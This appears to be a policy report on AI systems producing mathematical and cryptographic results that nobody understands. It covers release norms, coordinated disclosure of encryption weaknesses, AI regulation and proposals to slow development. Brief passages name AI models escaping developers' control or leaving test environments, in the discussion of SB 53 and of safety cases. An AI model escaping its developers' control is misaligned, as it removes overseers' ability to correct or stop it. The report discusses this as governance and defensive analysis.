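| Share of deployed designs that no one can explain | People are relying on more answers they don't understand | No. Some drug labels say that the mechanism is unknown |
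| Time from a result to an independent explanation | Understanding is falling behind discovery | No, though people can work it out for famous proofs |
| Share of code changes that no person has reviewed | Fewer people would notice a dangerous connection | Some companies, for their own code; few publish it |
| Number of organisations using the same unexplained design | A single fault would do more damage | Not in general. Financial regulators have begun to look at shared AI suppliers |
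| Number of listed assumptions that a new model weakens | Existing systems need replacing sooner | Developers and governments for some encryption, mostly in secret |
| Time needed to return to an older method | The decision to use the design is becoming irreversible | Some critical industries test their backups, but not for this purpose |

The last sign, which comes most directly from Collingridge, is how long a company would need to go back to its old method. A company that could switch back in a day can reasonably risk using a design it doesn't understand, but it should want an explanation first if switching back would take five years.

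OpenAI's systems took 105 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and check a version of it in Lean. Mathematicians still did not fully understand the proof at the end of November, 83 days after the announcement, or about nineteen times as long as the systems had taken.

Any measure of how long specialists take to explain results has to include the results that are still unexplained. Suppose ten results appear in the same month, and a year later specialists have explained four of them, after one, two, two and three months. The average for those four is two months, but the median for all ten must be more than a year, because six have already gone twelve months without an explanation.

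Companies would also have an incentive to make the numbers look good. An AI model can write a fluent explanation of almost anything, and the chess experiments showed that such explanations can be nearly useless. A stricter count would include only explanations that someone outside the company could use to predict how the design behaves in a new situation. For example, an engineer who claims to understand an antenna could predict how thinning one part will change its signal, then measure the result.

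Testing every design would be too much work, but a sample would do. If a statistical agency tested 400 designs chosen at random, it could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that nobody can explain. It would first have to decide what counts as one design, and companies would have to give its testers access. A cheaper start would be to add a question to the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, asking firms whether they rely on anything designed by AI that none of their staff or suppliers can explain. Some firms would overstate how much they understand, and others would not know whether they rely on such designs.

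## Who should decide how a result nobody understands is released?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when outsiders would see their models' results. They published some immediately, showed some to chosen experts first, and kept others secret. The best arguments favour immediate publication for a theorem with no practical use. Deciding what to do with a result that could help break encryption is much harder, because attackers can read it too.

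### How mathematicians organised

Participants at a workshop in Leiden wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, modelled on earlier statements about open science. One of their concerns was that technology companies keep important details private. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024. Its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. The declaration also defends mathematicians' "choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence", as quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*.

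According to Science Media Centre España's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten research problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens. In the same announcement, the company expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effects, including the declaration's signatories.

The Navier–Stokes announcement brought a stronger reaction. Three days later, on 11 September, mathematicians published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, objecting to companies using open problems as benchmarks for their models. The signatories included 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under forty, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians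 had endorsed the letter.

OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They are unpaid and can publish any advice they like, but no company has to follow it. They also do not advise OpenAI on the pace of its internal progress, which largely determines how many unexplained results accumulate. On 21 September, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its newest model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

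In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) accepted that nine people cannot represent all mathematicians, and that AI companies would try to use the group for publicity. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they refused to explain how to do better. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards, and that mathematicians should spend their energy organising themselves.

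### Rules for papers nobody understands

On 29 September, AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draw on more than 600 survey replies. AGMAI claims the support of "a clear plurality" of respondents, which may be less than half. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The remaining recommendations are for companies that continue anyway.

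By long custom, the authors of a mathematics paper understand its argument, have checked it and take responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants the usual rules to apply: that person posts the paper, submits it to a journal and gives talks about it. If nobody understands the proof, AGMAI asks the company to do the following:

1. **Improve the paper before releasing it.** The company should search for earlier work that contains the same ideas and cite it, even if the model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof in the normal style, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
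2. **Put it in an independent repository.** No AI company should control the site. Each paper needs a permanent identifier that others can cite, and the site should record later changes.
3. **Disclose how the model produced it.** This means the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
4. **Formalise it as far as possible.** The files should include one that holds only the theorem's statement, so that a program can confirm that the proof proves exactly that. If formalisation would take too long, the company should release the paper anyway and state how much a computer has checked.
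5. **Report the failures.** A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve.
6. **Pay for people to understand it.** The company should provide money in proportion to the work's importance and complexity, but existing non-profit organisations should decide who gets it.

Some of these rules would have prevented problems that have already occurred. AGMAI suggests adding data that links each passage of a paper to the matching code. Such links might have saved Bastounis and colleagues much of the two weeks they spent finding the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

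Reporting failures matters because it is hard to judge how capable a model is from its successes alone. A company that announces 90 solved problems may have tried 100 or 10,000. Mathematicians could also use the failures to see which problems are still worth a doctoral student's time, though the next model might solve some of them.

The rule about rewriting is less certain to help. A model can make a proof pleasant to read without making it easier to understand, as it can with an explanation of a chess move. AGMAI accepts that models may fall short of the standard mathematicians expect, and says the company should then pay people to finish the rewriting.

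### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after these recommendations appeared. It followed some of them in part.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used an unreleased model |
| Cite earlier work and write clearly | One reader noticed better citations; others found papers unintelligible |
| Use an independent scholarly repository | Used GitHub, a general site for sharing code |
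| Disclose the time and cost of each result | Gave an average amount of computing |
| Formalise the proofs | Did so for about 42% of the main results |
| Report failed attempts | Said it had tried roughly 4,000 problems, without listing the failures |
| Fund human understanding | Promised money for workshops and conferences |

The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's "central premise", that companies should not run such tests at all. AHM (2026) called the mass release "a demonstration of power" and denied that it was scholarship. OpenAI did disregard AGMAI's first request, but AGMAI evidently expected that, since it went on to write detailed rules for that case. A week was also very little time to rewrite 722 papers, though OpenAI could have chosen a later date or released fewer papers.

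### Showing results to chosen experts first

For its next release, OpenAI recruited outside experts. On 25 October, the day before the announcement, AGMAI advised companies not to choose in advance which mathematicians would receive results and present them to everyone else. It gave three reasons, according to smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*: access would be unequal, the company would borrow the experts' reputations, and its selection would be biased. OpenAI went ahead with the groups it had formed. It treated its three results differently:

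| Result | Expert group | What the public received on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture about waves | None | The manuscript |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams | The manuscript and Lean code |
| Yang–Mills existence | David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov | An announcement |

The computer scientists had little control over the release. According to GeekWeek, they spent ten days making the disproof easier to read before OpenAI published it. They stressed in an open letter that taking part did not mean certifying the result. Williams said they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would not be paid. The group can write its own explanations and take credit for them, since OpenAI claims no academic credit for its models' discoveries. Both groups must also make sure the researchers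 whose ideas the models used are properly credited, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

In an interview with AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi worried about who gets early access and who sets the direction of research. He said publishing a proof does not give others equal access to the tool that found it. Impagliazzo thought access to the model would be the closest substitute for hearing a human discoverer explain their thinking.

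The physicists had much more power, because OpenAI let them decide when to release the Yang–Mills proof. They kept its 1,147 pages private for about a month. They later said that they had "neither expected nor solicited" OpenAI's claim and felt responsible for checking it before distributing it. They compared this to the checks that arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, makes before it accepts a submission. A commenter on Peter Woit's post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* found the comparison misleading because OpenAI had already publicised the claim. The commenter thought a better comparison would be moderators who post the title and abstract of an extraordinary paper but withhold the paper.

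The commenter seems right, and the delay did harm. OpenAI had also claimed to have proved the existence of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", a larger theory that includes physicists' current account of the known particles. When the manuscript appeared, Woit pointed out that the theory had no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, and concluded that it had nothing to do with the Standard Model. He is a hostile critic and had taken only a quick look, but other physicists can easily check whether a theory has a Higgs field. They could have done so in October if they had had the paper.

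Keeping the written proof private after publishing the code also achieved little. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn the Lean code into written explanations, as Woit noted in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The physicists usefully checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and Jaffe was well qualified to judge because he had written the official description with Witten. But they could have done this after publication. AGMAI had called for the details to be released immediately.

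OpenAI's arrangement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the less harmful of its two. It gave three people a ten-day head start, and then everyone could look for mistakes. OpenAI admits that its approach may have problems and has asked how to broaden participation.

### Coordinated disclosure

Before a result is published, somebody has to judge whether it could do harm, which is difficult if nobody understands it. So far, the company that owns the model has usually made the first judgement. For example, OpenAI itself checked whether its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis threatened encryption.

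Security researchers who find a dangerous flaw usually follow *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix it before telling the public. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the product's maker, and they agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away, so that the maker has time to prepare a patch. Without a deadline, the maker could ignore the problem indefinitely.

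Even with software and chips, work on a fix can reveal the flaw. Google researchers told chip makers about Spectre and a related attack in June 2017, and everyone involved planned to disclose the attacks publicly on 9 January 2018. They had to do so six days early because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and started to guess the reason.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for a mathematical weakness than for a software flaw. Software usually has one maker, who can write a patch in weeks. No single maker can fix a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method, and thousands of organisations may use that method. They can't all keep a secret, and they may take years to replace it. A warning specific enough to show them what to replace would also help attackers find the weakness.

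On 3 December, for example, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. The move may be unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses, since quantum computers threaten P-256 anyway, but attackers can study such announcements for clues.

### Was Anthropic right to wait?

Anthropic tried a form of coordinated disclosure with its lattice papers. In November it privately sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. More than twenty cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published its assessment on 30 November, the same evening the papers came out.

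By then, rumours of a major breakthrough had spread. *Nature* reported on them on 26 November, and the review group's new website alarmed people further. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said Anthropic had briefed him, posted a *hash* of the main paper's title. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Nobody can directly turn it back into the text, but people can guess titles and check whether their hashes match. Someone had the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

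The attack turned out to be far from practical, and the mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy "shameful" because they had caused unnecessary panic. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) mostly blamed the commentators. In her view, the existence of a review group showed good preparation, but people had taken it as a sign of catastrophe.

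Glazer is right that this paper could have been published sooner without helping attackers. But Anthropic needed some time to find out that it was harmless, and outside cryptographers were better placed to judge that than the company. A private review of any length now attracts attention, though, and people outside it can't tell whether the result is harmless or disastrous.

### How long can a mathematical secret last?

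Secrecy gives defenders time only until someone else makes the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly invented the method now known as RSA. Three researchers in the United States invented it independently in 1977. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics rediscovered it and published it around 1990.

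AI may shorten these intervals considerably. OpenAI and Anthropic say their models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and the companies also separately found weaknesses in current encryption. But they have similar models and watch each other closely, so these cases don't show how soon a criminal group or a less advanced laboratory would catch up.

Suppose a hostile group has a fixed chance of rediscovering a weakness each month. The table uses invented monthly rates to show the chance that the weakness stays secret long enough for each of three kinds of repair.

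| Repair | 2% a month | 5% a month | 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software patch (1 month) | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's own systems (about 7 months) | 87% | 70% | 21% |
| US federal agencies, by 2030 (about 4 years) | 38% | 9% | Almost 0% |

Secrecy is therefore useful when the repair is quick, even if rediscovery is fairly likely, but it can't reliably protect a transition that takes years. It may still help, since each month without an attack lets more organisations finish the transition.

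Telling people that a weakness exists may also speed up its rediscovery. A rumour had been enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. If the government and the companies had said nothing in December, few organisations would have hurried to replace their encryption, but by announcing the weaknesses they told every rival that there was something to find.

### Unequal knowledge and unchecked claims

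While a weakness is secret, the people who know about it have an advantage. IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to strengthen a cipher that became a US standard. Designers elsewhere did not know about the attack, and some published ciphers it could break. Today OpenAI and Anthropic can move their most at-risk systems to new encryption first, while a bank in Brazil has to plan its move without knowing which of its systems those are.

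The NSA also has two conflicting jobs. It protects American communications and collects intelligence on foreign ones, so it could exploit an unpublished weakness while telling Americans to upgrade. There is no public evidence that it has done this with the new discoveries, but foreign governments have reason to wonder whether it has.

Secrecy also prevents outside checks. Cryptographers could assess the lattice papers themselves, but OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to their findings about current encryption. On 4 December, as a prank, the former drug executive Martin Shkreli claimed there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently do anything a quantum computer can, which would make RSA breakable. Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it publicly.

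A company could allow some outside checking without full publication by showing independent cryptographers the secret work and letting them publish their view of how serious it is. AGMAI opposes this kind of selective access in mathematics, but here the experts would have a good reason to see the result first. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has also asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each attack.

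### Should the research itself slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that it is essential to disclose dangerous findings responsibly. But she wants the research to continue, because people can trust encryption only after others have tried hard to break it. She also argues that mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them.

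OpenAI and Anthropic cite Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement. Both have a commercial interest in continuing, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but neither fact makes the argument wrong.

The NSA appears to disagree. It asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed this, and the NSA has not publicly explained its reasons.

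There is a reasonable case for such a request. Goldwasser argues that a pause might delay adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, even if it would not prevent them, and a two-year delay would be very useful to organisations that need four years to change their encryption. When a company finds an attack, spies can also steal its notes and the model that produced them. If adversaries are far behind, stealing this research could be their quickest route to the attack.

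But defenders would also learn less about the replacements during a pause. Anthropic's lattice papers made the company less confident in the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It is better to learn this while organisations are still installing the standards than after they have built them into billions of devices. A small secret team could keep testing the standards, but far fewer people could check its work.

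Whether a pause would help depends mostly on how far behind the adversaries are. A pause would gain little if they are three months behind, and could leave flaws in the replacements undiscovered, but it could cover most of the US government's transition if they are three years behind. The public has no good estimate of the gap, and the agencies best placed to make one are unlikely to publish it.

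AGMAI and the NSA have both asked AI companies to hold back, but for nearly opposite reasons. The mathematicians object to powerful research tools that only a few people can use, whereas the NSA reportedly wants fewer people to work on codes. A company would struggle to satisfy both by treating pure mathematics and cryptography separately, because the same work often belongs to both fields. For example, a fast way to factor large numbers would be both a major theorem and an attack on RSA.

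## What could governments and companies do to limit the damage?

In September 2021, high natural gas prices closed two fertiliser plants in Britain. The plants also sold carbon dioxide, a by-product, and supplied about 60% of what British industry used. Within days, food companies warned that they would run short of carbon dioxide, which they use to package meat and stun animals before slaughter. The government paid to restart one of the plants.

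Suppose an AI system designed a much cheaper way to make fertiliser that gave off no carbon dioxide. Even if the design worked and nobody misused it, the same carbon dioxide shortage could follow as older plants closed. Governments and companies could limit such damage by setting conditions on how people use opaque solutions, putting duties on AI developers, slowing AI development, or helping industries cope with surprises. Most of the new rules for advanced AI apply to developers and would probably not cover this case.

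### Conditions that depend on the stakes

Regulators could demand more evidence for an unexplained design when a mistake would do more harm. A rough way to measure the stakes is:

expected harm = chance of a fault × damage per day × days needed to notice and undo it

The table applies this to three uses, with invented figures.

| Use | Chance of a fault | Damage per day | Days to notice and undo | Expected harm |
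|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery's delivery routes | 5% | $2,000 | 2 | $200 |
| A hospital's appointment system | 5% | $50,000 | 10 | $25,000 |
| A coating inside a city's water pipes | 5% | $200,000 | 5,000 | $50 million |

Neither the bakery nor the hospital needs an explanation before trying its new system. The bakery can try the new routes and keep the old list as a backup. The hospital should check the requirements it can state exactly, such as never booking two operations in one theatre at the same time, and try the system in one department while keeping the old program ready.

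The coating is different mainly because the city would take almost fourteen years to discover a fault and dig up the pipes. To bring the expected harm down to the hospital's level, the city would have to reduce the chance of a fault from one in 20 to one in 40,000. No practical test can justify that much confidence in a material that might start to release something harmful after ten years. The city would need chemists who can explain how the coating ages. If the chemists can't, the city could limit the possible harm by first coating pipes on a few streets where they are easy to replace.

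Aviation authorities already sort aircraft software into five levels according to what a failure could do. Developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could cause a crash, 26 if the effect would be minor, and none if it would not affect safety. Illinois took a blunter approach in 2025 and banned AI systems from providing therapy, though therapists may still use them for paperwork.

Courts can also set conditions indirectly, through product liability. New EU liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a product is so complex that an injured person would struggle to prove it was defective, a judge can presume that it was, provided a defect is likely. That gives companies a reason to understand what they sell. But in most cases a company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of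 the time, which might be easy to show for an opaque design.

Demanding an explanation can also do harm. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, withholding it for three years to find out how it works would result in 3,000 avoidable deaths. Under a sensible rule, regulators would accept good trials instead, at least where harm appears quickly and doctors can stop the treatment.

Risks that grow as a design spreads are harder to deal with. An appointment system that is low-risk in one hospital could paralyse a country's health service if every hospital used it. Bank regulators handle a similar problem by requiring banks whose failure would damage the whole financial system to hold extra capital. A health regulator could likewise ask for more evidence once a tenth of hospitals used the same program, but it would need a record of which programs each hospital uses.

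Conditions on use would probably not have stopped the fertiliser design, because each plant that adopted it would be safe and the shortage would come from other plants closing.

### Duties on AI developers

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risks broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole. However, the code of practice that helps companies comply names only four risks that they must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, but they have to think of those themselves. Most of the duties also apply only if a company puts its model on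 the EU market, and several of the autumn's proofs came from unreleased models.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, have not yet taken effect. They would cover an AI safety system in a city's water supply, for example, but not a fertiliser plant just because an AI system had designed it.

California's law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an AI system escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

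New York's similar law will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article by itbb. itbb complains that both states replaced safety duties with transparency requirements. The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI rules.

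His administration prefers voluntary commitments. Under a June 2026 order, companies may give the government their most powerful models to test up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This single page commits each company to four layers of oversight:

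- internal controls on its models, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- a team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. Its stated aim is that a company's technology "behaves as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A model that designed a better fertiliser process when asked would meet that aim even if the new process disrupted the industry.

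| Rule | Legally binding? | Would it catch the fertiliser design? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the developer thought of the risk and had put the model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, because the harm is of the wrong kind |
| New York's law | Yes, from January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| White House accord | No | No, because the model worked properly |

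It would probably be a mistake for lawmakers to add economic disruption to the list of dangers. Almost every valuable invention upsets some industry, so established companies could use the rule to block competitors. The AI developer also might not know about a disruptive design, since a chemical company could produce it privately with a rented model.

A narrower duty seems more useful, requiring developers to tell the relevant regulator if their own tests show that a model could overturn an assumption others rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic did this voluntarily when they found the encryption weaknesses. The June order also calls for a clearinghouse to share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the government could widen it to include other kinds of vulnerability. This would still miss the fertiliser process unless somebody had written down that food companies depend on fertiliser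 plants.

### Slowing the pace

Regulators would have more time to learn about such dependencies if new results arrived more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

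Amodei made a more specific proposal in September: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An agreement on the pace of AI development could work like the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would be told so that they could pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and putting safeguards in place.

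Slowing the flow of results could greatly help the people trying to understand them. In the earlier invented example, cutting new results from 60 a month to 30 would shorten the wait for a result produced at the end of the first year from two years to six months. But pausing the training of new models would not necessarily slow the flow, because existing models can keep producing results. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, for example, all came from one model. A pause in training would have to come with limits on how companies use the models they already have.

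A pause triggered by dangerous abilities might also start too late, because a model could design chemical processes without failing any test for weapons or hacking.

OpenAI has turned to *safety cases* for training. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. British law has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For a training run, a company might argue that the model can't leave its test environment and that staff would notice if it tried. It would be much harder to argue that the model's correct answers will do no damage, because nobody knows yet what those answers will be.

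### Who would agree to slow down?

A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, who may produce the same results almost as soon. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company would prefer a general slowdown but none can risk starting it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary because companies can delay individual models, as Meta did with one of its own. Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

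A government could solve both problems by requiring everyone to slow down. US President Trump opposes this. He does not share critics' fears about AI and maintains that nobody can slow its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

Yet his administration has already delayed particular models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. The government can therefore slow some releases when it sees a threat to national security, but it has shown no sign of doing so to give mathematicians or chemical companies more time.

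The companies and the government began to coordinate more closely in December, but mainly on audits and public statements. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set for the accord on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its promises, though there is still no penalty for breaking them.

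Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement on encryption after consulting the government about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as an attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages that had confused even security experts and contributed to a plunge in cryptocurrency prices. Clear warnings can limit damage by themselves, because people who misunderstand a threat may sell in a panic or ignore it.

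In the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. But they did not agree to slow down, and according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), they appear to be continuing their tests despite the NSA's reported request for a pause.

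Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due by about 1 February, 120 days after the force was announced on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force plans to consult the operators of critical infrastructure, who know more than AI companies do about what their industries depend on.

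### Across borders

Even a strict national law would apply only to developers and users within its reach, and no country can withdraw a theorem once someone has published it. In the early 1990s, for example, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. But supporters of one program, PGP, printed its code in books, which they could export legally, and people abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

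Governments can still warn one another and agree on how to respond. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that detects a possible international health emergency must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing it. A similar rule could cover a widely used material that turned out to be toxic, since every country would want to know.

Disclosure would work less well when the holder of a secret benefits from keeping it. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither is likely to use it to tell the other about an encryption weakness that its own spies could exploit.

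It still makes sense to set up such channels before a crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, believed the United States would have chosen a far riskier course if forced to decide within a day. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line only in 1963, the year after the crisis. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Kennedy to argue that governments facing much faster change should build institutions in advance.

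Countries can also share replacements without a treaty. Two Belgians designed the American encryption standard AES, which NIST chose through an open competition. Rival governments can use such a standard because their own experts can examine it.

### Preparing to cope

If people can't prevent a result from spreading, they can reduce the harm it does when it arrives. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define it as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They are mostly concerned with harmful uses of AI, such as election manipulation, but their three kinds of response also suit a useful design with bad side effects:

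- *Avoid* the harm. Fertiliser plants could have to give six months' notice before closing.
- *Defend* against it. Food companies could store more carbon dioxide or sign contracts with a second kind of supplier.
- *Remedy* it. The government could pay for emergency supplies and support workers who lose their jobs.

None of these measures requires anyone to understand the new process, and all three would also have helped in 2021, when the cause was the price of gas.

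Adapting to new AI capabilities takes time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it spreads widely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should expect capabilities to become cheap and use this period to prepare.

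The buffer's length depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose that finding a certain kind of attack costs $10 million today and that a criminal group can spend $100,000. The group will be able to afford it in about four years if the cost falls by a factor of three each year, or in two years if it falls by a factor of ten.

Publishing a result online can remove the buffer altogether, because groups that lack the resources to find it themselves can use it immediately. Toner's approach therefore works best when the risk comes from the ability to find new solutions, or from physical products that take time to build, and it gives little protection against a published algorithm.

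Companies can prepare by keeping parts replaceable, just as crypto-agile systems let organisations replace their encryption. A water company might buy an AI-designed pump controller only if it has standard connections, so that engineers can swap in an older model within a day. The company would also need to keep some older controllers in storage.

Old systems are easy to lose because they cost money even when nothing is going wrong. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of radio beacons that ships had used for navigation, to save about $190 million over five years. The decision seemed reasonable because GPS was more accurate. Eight years later, Congress was worried that GPS signals could fail and ordered the government to create a land-based backup for its timing signals.

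A company may also rationally refuse to pay for a backup that society needs. If the backup costs $1 million a year and has a 2% chance each year of preventing a $30 million loss to the company, it saves the company only $600,000 a year on average. But if customers and suppliers would lose another $70 million, the backup is worth $2 million a year in total. Governments therefore have a good reason to require or subsidise backups in critical industries. They would still have to decide which industries are critical, and they could easily miss one, as the food companies' need for fertiliser plants shows.

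Human skills are also a kind of backup, and they can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the fall, but a fall of that size within months is worrying.

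Hospitals could maintain doctors' skills by having them do some examinations without AI. The US Naval Academy took a similar approach in 2015, when it resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars. Trainee navigators can check their answers against GPS, but a doctor working without AI may miss a growth that the AI would have found. To avoid that, the doctor could examine the patient first and then have the AI check for anything missed, though this would make appointments longer.
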